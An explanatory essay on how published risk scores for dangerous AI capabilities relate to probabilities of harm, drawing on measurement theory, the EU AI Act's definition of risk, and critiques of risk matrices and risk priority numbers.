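# Reading risk scores for dangerous AI capabilities as probabilities of harm

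## What the scores are, and what a probability of harm must specify

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They usually publish the outcome as a risk score, which is a level, number of points, colour or word that ranks a model or hazard by danger. Outside assessors also publish scores, and companies use some scores to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. A probability of harm is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely a stated harmful event is, in a stated period and under stated conditions. The two are easy to confuse because many risk scores look like fractions or percentages and both are called "risk".

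The chip maker NVIDIA, for instance, scores each hazard that a model might present from 1 to 64. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) calculate the score by multiplying ratings for the hazard's likelihood, its severity, and how hard it is to notice or predict. A score of 32 therefore doesn't mean an even chance of harm, though a reader may well take it that way. On their table, a "low probability" hazard and a "high probability" one can both score 32. They write that the exact figure "does not provide much insight" and that it is useful for comparing models and hazards with one another.

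### Kinds of score in use

The large developers mostly use capability levels. A developer describes in advance an ability that would call for new safeguards (a capability threshold) and then checks whether each new model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve developers that have published one, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The terminology can be confusing. OpenAI's 2023 policy called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but it defined them by what a model can do and gave neither a likelihood nor a severity, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) pointed out.

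Point scores like NVIDIA's combine several ratings into one number. Colour ratings sort models by which lines they cross. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed a red line for extreme dangers and a yellow line below it as an early warning. Models that stay under the yellow line would need only basic testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory still works in that tradition, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) names the same "law" as the guide for its tests of thirteen models.

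A composite index combines many test results into one number. Concordia AI, which monitors models from 15 developers, publishes a Risk Index for each of four kinds of danger. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest index rose 31% for cyber offence and 50% for loss of control over one year. A 50% rise in the index need not match any particular rise in the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

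Test success rates look the most like probabilities, and in a narrow sense they are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts models' success rate on hour-long software tasks at over 40%, up from under 5% in late 2023. The 40% figure is a fair estimate of how often a model will finish such a task in a test. But it is the probability of a finished task, and harm follows only if someone uses the skill maliciously and succeeds at everything else the attack requires.

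Risk estimates can also be words. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to estimate risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the code accepts "moderate" or "critical" as an estimate, as well as risk matrices and full probability distributions. A developer can therefore meet the request without stating a probability.

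### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

Most of these scores measure hazard. A hazard is something that could cause harm, regardless of how likely the harm is. Exposure is the contact between the hazard and the world, including how many people use the model, what access they have, and what they want from it. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Risk, as safety engineers use the term, combines the probability of harm with its severity. A model presents the same hazard on an isolated research server as on a public download page, but its exposure, and therefore its risk, is very different.

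The word "risk" has no single official meaning. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two definitions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31000, a general management standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so risk can include outcomes better than expected.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability assessments as a way to find out whether a model has capabilities that "could increase risks to public safety and security". The word "could" makes this a question about hazard. Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, because the outcome also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. In 2024 they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability might cause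 large-scale harm and seldom considered how likely that was, and they warned that this can make thresholds too strict. Neglecting likelihood can also make thresholds too lenient, because a modest hazard that hundreds of millions of users can reach may do more damage than a grave one that only a dozen vetted researchers can reach.

### What a probability of harm must name

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long set numerical limits on risk, some of which Koessler and colleagues collected. The US aviation limit for a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The aviation number is a thousand times smaller than the lower nuclear one, but it is per hour rather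 than per year. An aircraft that flew without a break for a year, or 8,760 hours, at the aviation limit would have about a nine in a million chance of such a failure, which lies between the two nuclear figures. The limits also cover different events, since one applies to the failure of an aircraft and the other to a death near a plant.

A probability of harm must first specify a precise event, such as "at least one attack carried out with the model's help kills 100 people or more". "Misuse" is too vague to have a probability. A developer might prefer to estimate the chance that a terrorist group acquires a biological weapon, which is easier than estimating deaths, but that chance is also higher because a group that has a weapon may fail to use it. The probability also depends on how many scenarios the event includes. US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million for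 each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) and later set one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The change raised the permitted total only from 90 to 100 in a million, though the figure in the rule more than tripled.

The choice of time period alone can determine the estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit an AI company's business cycle, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year figure would not capture that risk.

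A probability of harm must also specify a population or a number of uses. The US nuclear limit for individuals applies to people within one mile of a plant, and the limit for society applies to everyone within 50 miles. AI companies serve the whole world, so distance is of little use, and the number of users or uses has to replace it.

A probability of harm must specify release conditions and safeguards because the same model can be offered in very different ways. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has fewer opportunities to reduce risk once people can download a model. If a company offers the model only through its own interface, the estimate depends on filters and account checks, and it should include the chance that users get around them or that thieves copy the model.

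A probability of harm must also specify a baseline. Criminals attacked computer networks before language models existed, so for such harms the useful figure is the increase that the model causes. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Yet their own example, in which a company accepts "a 0.01% increase" in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon, could be read either way. If the risk without the model were 1% a year, an absolute increase of 0.01 percentage points would bring it to 1.01%, while a relative increase of 0.01% would bring it to 1.0001%, a hundredth of the added risk. It's also unclear what "without the model" means when rivals have similar models or will soon. If every company counts its competitors' expected releases in the baseline,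 each model seems to add almost no risk, even if all the companies are being reckless.

A complete statement would run something like this: the probability that at least one attack with the model's help kills 100 people or more, anywhere in the world, within twelve months of release to ten million users through the company's own interface with its present filters, is 2 in 10,000 higher than if the company had not released the model. (The figures are invented.)

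Developers have published little in this form. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) graded five companies on whether they state the risk they will tolerate as a numerical severity times a numerical probability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got 0%, and xAI got 50%. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute was still urging Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. In the developers' defence, Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable that companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

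### Frequency and degree of belief

Two people can agree on all these particulars and still mean different things by "probability". The frequency reading defines it as the share of similar cases in which the event happens over a long run. The degree-of-belief reading, usually called Bayesian, defines it as how strongly someone expects the event given what they know. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an estimate made before seeing the data, and revises it as the data arrive.

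Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) write in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a frequentist may assign a probability of 0 to an event nobody has yet observed, while a Bayesian, because of the prior, will assign one above 0. Suppose a developer logs 1,000 independent uses and sees no harm. The observed frequency is 0, but a Bayesian who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would now estimate 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%. The contrast is slightly unfair to frequentists, because most would also report an upper confidence bound, which is about 0.3% at the usual 95% level.

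This kind of counting isn't possible for a one-off catastrophe, because a company releases a given model only once. The number of disasters across all past releases of advanced models is a poor guide, because those models were weaker, which is probably why the number is low. Gasiola and colleagues give the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon as an example of an event too rare or too far in the future for anyone to measure its probability. A figure such as "one in 10,000" for an event like that can only be a degree of belief. It may be a careful one with good evidence behind it, but a reader needs to know whose belief it is and what it is based on.

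### From one use to a year of uses

Take a harm with a chance of one in a million per use. If uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ uses is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{n}$$

At 1,000 uses a year this comes to about 0.001. At 10 million uses a year it is about 0.99995, and the expected number of harms is ten. The model and its hazard are the same in both cases, so a score based only on the model would be the same too.

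The yearly probability depends heavily on the assumption that uses fail independently. Suppose instead that harm can come only from one hidden flaw, which has a one in a thousand chance of existing, and that if it exists, one use in a thousand causes harm. The chance of harm per use is still one in a million, and the expected number of harms in 10 million uses is still ten. But the chance of at least one harm is now only about one in a thousand, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 there is no flaw. In the remaining case there are about 10,000 harms. A per-use probability is therefore not enough to give a yearly one, and the estimator must also say whether the uses fail independently or together.

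### The event that the EU AI Act leaves open

The EU AI Act bans some AI systems, imposes duties on others and leaves the rest unregulated, depending on their risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, describes risk as a "combination" of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. Gasiola and colleagues show that this wording does not specify which event the probability refers to. It could be harm from one particular interaction, which is nearly always unlikely, or harm from any interaction during the year, which is much more likely because the chances add up across people and over time. On the figures above, a provider who reported one in a million and a regulator who reported near-certainty would both have followed the definition.

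They compare it to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain, which might mean that it rained on 40% of similar days, that it will rain for 40% of the day, or that it will rain over 40% of the area. Their example from technology is social media, where each post may do very little harm to a user's mental health while the accumulated effect is large.

The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, also included a definition of "significant risk". The definition mentioned the intensity and duration of the effects and whether they reach one person or many, which would have helped specify severity, but it didn't include a time period or a number of uses.

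"Combination" is open as well. The obvious reading is expected risk, the sum of each harm's probability times its severity:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_{E} P(E) \times s(E)$$

On that reading, an extreme harm with a tiny probability can count as a minor risk. But the Act bans some practices no matter how unlikely the harm is, so Gasiola and colleagues conclude that risk under the Act depends first on severity and then on probability.

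The ambiguity matters because the Act leaves much of the assessment to the companies it regulates. A provider whose system falls in one of the listed high-risk areas can avoid the high-risk class by judging that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" to mean that providers and deployers pick whichever interpretation gives them the lower class. In their example, a provider adopts the frequency interpretation and deliberately collects little data. It observes no harm, so it estimates a probability of 0 and therefore a risk of 0.

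Their remedy is to require estimates under several interpretations. The upper confidence bound, which they mention as the cautious option, looks especially useful against this trick. The 95% bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 independent uses without harm, but about 26% after only ten. A regulator who asked for that bound would give the provider a reason to collect more data.

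## Finding out what kind of scale a score is on

Few published risk scores come with a stated event, period and baseline, so readers often have to work out what the numbers can support from the numbers themselves. Measurement theory offers a method. Its usual vocabulary grew out of a dispute among British scientists, who spent seven years on a committee debating whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness and did not reach agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement". He proposed to count any consistent rule for assigning numerals as measurement, and then to ask what kind of scale the rule produces. The same question can be applied to scores for danger, which is at least as elusive as loudness.

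### From things to numbers

The representational theory of measurement treats a scale as a way of matching objects and the relations among them with numbers and the relations among those. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott, 2024) uses length as an example. One rod is at least as long as another exactly when its number is at least as large. The number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers, which is why adding metres makes sense.

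Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide measurement into two problems. The representation problem is to show that a matching set of numbers exists. The uniqueness problem is to find out how much freedom remains in choosing those numbers, which defines the type of scale.

For a plain ranking, both problems have a simple answer, which Elliott takes from the standard treatise, *Foundations of Measurement* (1971) by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. Numbers can reproduce a ranking of a finite set of objects if the ranking covers every pair and is consistent. Consistent means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Any other assignment of numbers works equally well if it preserves the order and the ties.

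Rankings of AI models can easily break these conditions. A panel might judge model A worse than model B for cyber attacks and B worse than A for biological weapons, and decline to rank them overall. A single number per model can't reproduce an overall order with that gap. Luce and Narens (1981) hold that all measurement rests on an ordering of the objects, so an evaluator who publishes an overall danger number for A and B has added a judgement that the panel didn't make.

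### The five scale types

Relabelling a scale means replacing each of its numbers with another according to some rule. A relabelling is allowed if it keeps all the information in the old numbers. Stevens used this idea to distinguish four types of scale, and Suppes and Zinnes include a fifth, the absolute scale.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only names, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, mineralogists rank minerals by which one scratches which, and the ranks don't show how much harder one mineral is than the next. On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, differences can be compared but the zero is arbitrary. On a ratio scale, such as length, the zero is not arbitrary but the unit is. On an absolute scale, such as a count of the people in a room, both the zero and the unit are fixed.

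| Scale | Allowed relabelling | Example | Order | Differences | "Twice as much" | Comparing averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any that keeps different things apart | shirt numbers | no | no | no | no |
| Ordinal | any that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | yes | no | no | not in general |
| Interval | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | temperature in Celsius | yes | yes | no | yes |
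| Ratio | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Absolute | none | number of people | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Stevens classed counting as a ratio scale, and we can change the unit, for example by counting eggs in dozens. Suppes and Zinnes call it an absolute scale because the number of things in a collection involves no arbitrary unit.

Concordia AI found that its highest index for loss of control rose 50% in a year. That percentage is meaningful only if the index is a ratio scale, which has a true zero, rather than an interval scale. A rise from 20 to 30 points is 50%, but if the index started at 100 instead of 0, the same change would be from 120 to 130, or about 8%.

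### Claims that survive relabelling

Suppes and Zinnes turn the classification into a test. A numerical claim is meaningful if and only if every allowed relabelling leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. False claims can pass, since the test is only for whether a claim's truth or falsity depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. They also concede that passing may not be enough, because a particular science can impose further conditions.

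They illustrate this with the weather. If yesterday's maximum was 100°F and today's is 110°F, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8° and 43.3°, and the ratio is 1.15. "Today is 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

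The test applies to whole claims rather than to the individual sums behind them. "The maxima of Monday and Tuesday add up to more than Wednesday's" fails for Celsius and Fahrenheit because moving the zero can change whether it is true. "January's average maximum was higher than February's" passes, even though calculating an average involves adding temperatures, because moving the zero shifts both averages by the same amount.

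On an ordinal scale, however, averages run into trouble. Suppose a developer rates each hazard low, moderate, high or critical, and codes the levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Another analyst, who thinks a critical hazard far worse than the rest, codes the same levels 1, 2, 10 and 100. Both codings keep the order, so on an ordinal scale both are allowed. They then average the ratings of two models, each rated for three hazards:

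| Model | Ratings | Average with 1, 2, 3, 4 | Average with 1, 2, 10, 100 | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | high, high, high | 3.00 | 10.00 | high | high |
| B | moderate, moderate, critical | 2.67 | 34.67 | moderate | critical |

Model A looks more dangerous under the first coding and model B under the second, even though the ratings are the same and "critical" ranks above "high" in both. So the claim that A is worse on average fails the test.

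Even knowing that each step up the scale is larger than the one before doesn't settle which model is ahead. The coding 1, 2, 4, 7 also has growing steps, and with it model A averages 4.00 and model B 3.67, so A is ahead again.

Model A has the worse median rating, but model B has the worse maximum, whatever numbers are assigned to the levels, as long as they keep the same order. Both comparisons are meaningful, and which one to use depends on whether the developer cares more about the typical hazard or the worst one. With four hazards instead of three, the median can fall between two levels. Stevens warned that placing a midpoint by interpolation assumes equal steps between levels, which an ordinal scale lacks.

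A comparison of averages can be safe in one case. If each model's ratings are sorted from lowest to highest, and model C's rating is at least as high as model D's in every position and higher in at least one, then C has the higher average under every numerical coding that keeps the ratings in order. For example, this is true if C is rated moderate, high and critical, and D is rated low, high and high. A reader who has the individual ratings can check for this without choosing any numbers.

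### Why an ordinal score is not a probability

Probabilities follow strict rules. An impossible event has probability 0 and a certain event has probability 1. If two events can't both happen, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Now suppose someone replaces every probability $p$ by a new number $f(p)$, and the new numbers still obey these rules. Then

$$f(0) = 0, \qquad f(1) = 1, \qquad f(p+q) = f(p) + f(q) \ \text{ whenever } p + q \le 1.$$

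In a fair lottery with $n$ tickets, exactly one of which wins, each ticket has probability $1/n$, so $f$ gives every ticket the same new number. These $n$ numbers must add up to 1, so each is $1/n$ again. Someone who holds $m$ tickets has a chance of $m/n$, and by addition the new number for that chance is also $m/n$. So $f$ leaves every fraction unchanged. Since no probability is negative, the addition rule also prevents $f$ from reversing the order of two values. A probability that isn't a fraction must therefore stay between any fractions above and below it, however close they are, so it can't change either. The only relabelling that keeps the rules is the one that changes nothing, so probability is on an absolute scale.

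The four-level danger rating allows any relabelling that keeps the order, so it carries too little information to be a probability. Even if its levels rank hazards by how likely they are to cause harm within a year, the probabilities behind them could be 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, or they could be 0.001, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.9. Both sets fit the ranking, but a critical hazard has a 1 in 250 chance of causing harm under the first and a 9 in 10 chance under the second. Someone who knows only the level can't tell which set is right.

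Probabilities can be relabelled, for example by writing 20% instead of 0.2. Elliott stresses that a uniqueness result may hold only among assignments in a particular format, and he quotes Builes and colleagues, for whom a confidence of 0.69 could as well be 69, or 732.6, in a suitably structured system. The claim that probability allows no relabelling therefore depends on the convention that certainty is 1. The argument still holds without that convention, because writing percentages changes the value for certainty from 1 to 100 along with every other value, and anyone can convert back by dividing by 100. A four-level rating can't be converted this way because it has no value for certainty.

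The lottery in the proof matters too. If harm and no harm were the only events under consideration, the rules would leave much more freedom. The formula

$$f(p) = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

turns 0.2 into about 0.06 and 0.8 into about 0.94. The new numbers still add up to 1 and keep the same order. What rules them out is comparison with other events, such as drawing one marked ball from five. Elliott cautions in general that structural conditions of this sort often account for much of a uniqueness result's strength. In practice, an expert who ranks harm as less likely than no harm has said only that its probability is below one half.

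A label can still stand for a probability if its author defines it that way. If "high" is defined as a 1% to 10% chance of a stated event in a stated year, a reader can use that range. The number assigned to "high", whether 3 or 10, adds no information beyond that definition.

### Unitless ratios, percentages and scores from 0 to 1

Some scores look more like probabilities than a danger level does, and they need separate arguments.

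A ratio of two quantities in the same unit has no unit of its own, but that does not make it a probability. One example in Suppes and Zinnes is the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's on 3 July 1814, which they put at 1.42. The figure is the same in pounds and in kilograms, and it cannot be a probability because it is greater than 1. The inverse ratio, about 0.70, is between 0 and 1 but is not a probability either. The hazard quotient that toxicologists use, which divides a person's exposure to a substance by a dose judged to be without appreciable risk, is a ratio of this kind.

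An absolute scale isn't sufficient for a probability either, since a count of security incidents is on an absolute scale and can be 40.

Percentages of marks are harder to classify because they can also be read as real probabilities. Suppose one model answers 18 of 60 questions about dangerous biology correctly and another answers 36. If an examiner picks one of the 60 at random, the chance that the model's recorded answer is correct is 30% for the first model and 60% for the second. But these are chances of a correct answer on that list of questions, which does not itself harm anyone.

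A score of 60% on a 60-question test does not show twice the dangerous knowledge of 30%. If the examiner adds 40 easy questions that both models get right, the scores become 76% and 58%. The order is the same, but the higher score is now only 1.3 times the lower one. The ratio between the scores therefore depends on which questions are on the test, as well as on what the models know. Stevens's 1959 table of scales, as reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as an example of an ordinal scale and numbers of things as an example of a ratio scale. The same 36 correct answers can be treated as ratio data when the reader wants to count answers, and as ordinal data when the reader wants to measure the ability behind them.

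The third lookalike is a score that someone has squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A common formula is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where $x$ is the model's raw score and the other two values are the lowest and highest in the comparison. With raw scores of 20, 35 and 60, the normalised scores are 0, 0.375 and 1. The 0 belongs to the lowest-scoring model, which may still be dangerous, and the 1 belongs to the highest, which may never harm anyone. If a fourth model then arrives with a raw score of 100, the middle model's 0.375 drops to about 0.19, though nothing about that model or its users has changed.

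Fixing the endpoints at 0 and 1 also doesn't determine the values in between. Squaring every normalised score keeps 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and all the scores in the same order, but it turns 0.5 into 0.25. Squaring probabilities would break the addition rule, under which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes sum to the probability that one of them happens. Normalised scores usually don't have to follow such a rule, so two mutually exclusive outcomes could score 0.6 and 0.7, which add up to more than 1.

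### The dispute over Stevens's rules

Many statisticians and psychologists have rejected Stevens's rules, or at least their use to forbid calculations. The best-known attack is a parable published in 1953 by the psychologist Frederic Lord. A professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine, and some players complain that theirs are too low. A statistician adds up the numbers that went into the machine and finds a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0. The professor protests that football numbers can't be added, and the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* (Bennett, 1954) quotes this reply back at Lord.

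The statistician has a good point. If the machine drew 1,600 numbers at random, their average would typically be within about 0.4 of 54.3 (the standard deviation divided by the square root of 1,600). An average of 50 would give the players good reason to suspect the machine. But this is a conclusion about how the machine gave out numbers, not about which players are better at football.

Lord's parable does show that the rules have limits. Suppose two teams of assessors each rate a random half of a large set of models, and one team's average rating is much higher. The averages are good evidence that the teams rate differently, even if the ratings are only ordinal. But they don't show that a model with a higher average is more dangerous, let alone by how much. So whether a critic should object to an average of ordinal ratings depends on what the assessor concludes from it.

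The argument was still going forty years later, in 1993, when a newsletter of the American Statistical Association printed an email exchange led by Warren Sarle and Paul Velleman. *Measurement Theory: Fallacies and Transformations* describes the debate as being about how far the permitted relabellings should control an analysis. The same year, Velleman and Leland Wilkinson objected that a scale type isn't a fixed property of data, because it depends on the question and on what else the analyst knows. In an incident log numbered from 1, for example, the number 40 identifies one incident. It also gives the incident's place in time and, if nobody has deleted anything, the number of incidents so far.

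This objection works against anyone who calls a column of figures ordinal just by looking at it. It does little to weaken the representational theory, because Suppes and Zinnes had already written that you can't determine the scale type from the numbers without knowing what they represent. In the argument about probability, "this danger rating is ordinal" should therefore mean that nothing in the way the assessors produced the rating justifies treating it as more than an order. A developer can rebut that claim with evidence.

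Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He allowed that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results and that banning it would probably do no good, but he added that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. If the steps are as unequal as in the coding 1, 2, 10, 100, the average could be very wrong.

The psychologist Joel Michell raised the deeper doubt that many attributes may not be quantities at all. People can often put things in order even when the order doesn't reflect an amount of anything, and Michell complained that psychologists tend to assume the amount exists instead of testing for it. He called this "pathological", and *Measurement Theory: Why it is Possible to Measure Psychological Phenomena*, a chapter of an online textbook, repeats the judgement with approval.

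Elliott explains conjoint measurement, a way to test whether an attribute is a quantity. It starts by ranking combinations of two factors, such as temperature and humidity ranked by the discomfort they cause together. If each factor contributes separately, a temperature that is worse than another at one humidity must be at least as bad at every other humidity. Theorists call this "independence". A further condition, double cancellation, requires certain pairs of comparisons to imply a third, just as adding two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives a new one.

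Danger from AI models could easily fail the independence condition. One model might write excellent attack code while another gives excellent laboratory advice. The first would be more dangerous when used by computer criminals, and the second when used by trained biologists. Because the ranking reverses depending on the users, no number assigned to a model alone could represent its separate contribution to danger.

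Michell's doubt therefore strengthens the case against averaging danger levels. The problem may be more than a lack of evidence that the steps are equal, because there may be no amount of danger for the steps to divide. But his doubt also reaches some probabilities. Frequencies are safe, since they come from counts. A degree of belief is a psychological attribute, and if beliefs had only an order, an expert's "one in 10,000" would be as ordinal as a danger level. Elliott points out that many theories of rational belief and decision assume more than an order, and he prefers to ground the numbers in the way beliefs and desires together produce choices. On that approach the expert's figure has content if, for example, she would be indifferent between a prize that pays out if the harm happens and the same prize on one ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000. (This assumes that she doesn't care about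 the prize more in one case than in the other, which is doubtful for a catastrophe.)

Scores that measure no established quantity may still be useful. Suppes and Zinnes remark that mental tests, questionnaires and indices often measure no such quantity, but that their popularity suggests it would be too strong to call them useless. A danger index of this kind could still predict harm, but its users would have to show that with evidence about outcomes, because the scores alone can't establish it.

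### Questions to put to a score's documentation

Stevens ended his article with a practical test, which is to see how much one can change the values while the scale still serves all its purposes. If adding the same amount to every value does no damage, it isn't a ratio scale. If squaring the values does no damage either, it isn't an interval scale, and if one can swap any two values, the numbers are only labels. For a published risk score, the test suggests questions such as these.

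1. **What did the assessors compare or count?** If they sorted models into described levels, the score is ordinal at best. If they counted successes in a known number of attempts, the share has a true zero, though only as a fact about those attempts.
2. **Would anything go wrong if the levels were 1, 2, 10 and 100?** A rule that triggers safeguards at "high" works the same way under any coding. A rule that triggers them at an average of 2.5 doesn't.
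3. **What evidence supports equal steps?** Narens (1981) notes that anyone who assumes a type of scale is implicitly making empirical assumptions about the thing measured. A developer who averages levels, or multiplies them as NVIDIA does, should be able to say what those assumptions are.
4. **What do the lowest and highest possible values mean?** For a probability they mean that the event is impossible or certain. "No dangerous capability found" and "highest in the comparison" are different things.
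5. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** It could be test questions, attempts at a task, the score of a human expert or the highest score on record. Only a share of cases can be an observed frequency, and the cases may not involve any harm.
6. **Can a model's score change when the developer adds other models or easier questions?** If so, the number partly describes the comparison or the test.
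7. **Do the scores of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to the score for "one or the other"?** If the documentation gives no rule for this, the score isn't a probability, even if it runs from 0 to 1.
8. **Which harmful event is the number about, and over what period?** A score could pass every other check and still be the probability of something harmless, such as a correct answer in a test.

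## Checking scores made by multiplying, adding or averaging ratings

Assessors produce many published risk scores by rating several things, such as how likely a hazard is and how bad it would be, and then multiplying, adding or averaging the ratings. Multiplication works when the numbers are actual probabilities and amounts. If one hazard has a 2% chance of costing $10 million and another has a 5% chance of costing $1 million, the expected losses are $200,000 and $50,000, and the first is still four times the second after converting both to euros. But when the numbers are codes for ranks, the result can depend on which codes the assessors chose, as it did with averages.

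### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors choose a row and a column for each hazard and read a colour or level from that cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox used a very small matrix to show that these levels can rank hazards in the wrong order.

Let a hazard's probability $p$ and consequence $c$ each range from 0 to 1. The hazard is rated "low" if both are at or below 0.5, "medium" if only one is above 0.5, and "high" if both are above 0.5. Its risk is the product $p \times c$. Suppose that all the hazards lie on the line $c = 0.75 - p$, so the more likely ones do less damage.

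| Probability | Consequence | Matrix level | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | low | 0.135 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.140 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.090 |

Both "low" hazards carry more risk than both "medium" ones. The risk on this line is $p(0.75 - p)$, which equals 0.125 at $p = 0.25$ and at $p = 0.5$, rises to about 0.141 between those points and falls outside them. The "low" hazards are exactly those with $p$ from 0.25 to 0.5, so the matrix gets every comparison between a "low" and a "medium" hazard on the line wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

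AI misuse may well follow this pattern. Scams written with a chatbot are common and mostly do limited damage, while an engineered pandemic would be very rare and enormously destructive. The matrix does much better if severity rises with likelihood instead. On the line $c = p$, it ranks every pair of hazards correctly or as a tie.

When hazards are spread evenly over the grid, the small matrix rarely ranks two of them in the wrong order. But it guarantees the right order only when one hazard is "high" and the other is "low", which is true of one in eight randomly chosen pairs.

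Cox also showed that if every red hazard is to carry more risk than every green one, a matrix can't have a red cell in its lowest-likelihood column when that column starts at zero. Some hazards in that column have a probability of almost zero, so their expected harm is also almost zero, however terrible the event would be. An organisation may have good reasons to colour "very unlikely but catastrophic" red, such as distrust of its own low estimates, but its colours then don't rank hazards by expected harm.

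In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, a study of the oil and gas industry, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel (2014) concluded that the defects are built into the structure of the method. One of their complaints is that some companies give the worst level the highest number and others give it the lowest, which can change how hazards rank. Suppose a company multiplies two ratings from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. A hazard rated 3 and 3 scores 9, and one rated 5 and 1 scores 5, so the first ranks as more serious. A second company makes the same judgements but counts 1 as the worst, so it rates the first hazard 3 and 3 and the second 1 and 5. The scores are still 9 and 5, but a lower score now means a more serious hazard, so the second ranks as more serious.

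Adding the ratings partly fixes the problem if each step in likelihood means ten times as likely and each step in severity means ten times as much damage. The ratings are then logarithms, so they should be added rather than multiplied. A hazard rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity has about the same expected damage as one rated 3 for both. Both sums are 6, while the products are 5 and 9. The sum is still coarse. Each level covers a factor of ten, so two hazards with the same two ratings can differ in expected damage by almost a factor of a hundred, and some hazards with a sum of 6 will be worse than some with a sum of 7.

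### The risk priority number

Engineers have used a three-factor version for decades in failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure in which a team lists the ways a part could fail. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect before it causes trouble. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

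Multiplying three whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 gives a score between 1 and 1,000, but only 120 different scores can occur. The product can't have a prime factor above 7, which rules out 11, 13, 22 and hundreds of other numbers. The gaps also widen towards the top, where the highest possible scores are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. A failure scored at 900 is therefore one step below the maximum, and the 100-point gap between them has no meaning.

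The effect of raising one rating by a point also depends on the other ratings. Raising the severity from 9 to 10 adds 100 points to the score if the other two ratings are 10, but only one point if they are 1. Very different failures can also get the same score. For example, a score of 100 could come from a failure that could kill the driver but that inspectors usually catch (rated 10, 5 and 2), or from a rattle that they almost never catch (rated 2, 5 and 10).

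Ties like this are the main reason the car industry stopped multiplying the ratings. In 2019 the American and German industry associations published the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, which objected that multiplying gives all three ratings equal weight and so leaves teams unsure what to tackle first. The handbook instead uses a table that assigns each combination of ratings a high, medium or low priority for action, giving most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection. These priorities are no closer to probabilities than the old scores were, but the associations had to choose each one deliberately instead of leaving it to the arithmetic, and a priority for action is what the team needs.

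### The case for scoring anyway

People who use such scores have a reasonable defence. A team can fill in a matrix in an afternoon, while a model that puts a probability on every step from a product to an injury can take months and may need data that nobody has. Rating the factors separately also makes a team discuss each of them, and it leaves a record that others can challenge. These benefits to discussion could be real even if the final arithmetic is poor.

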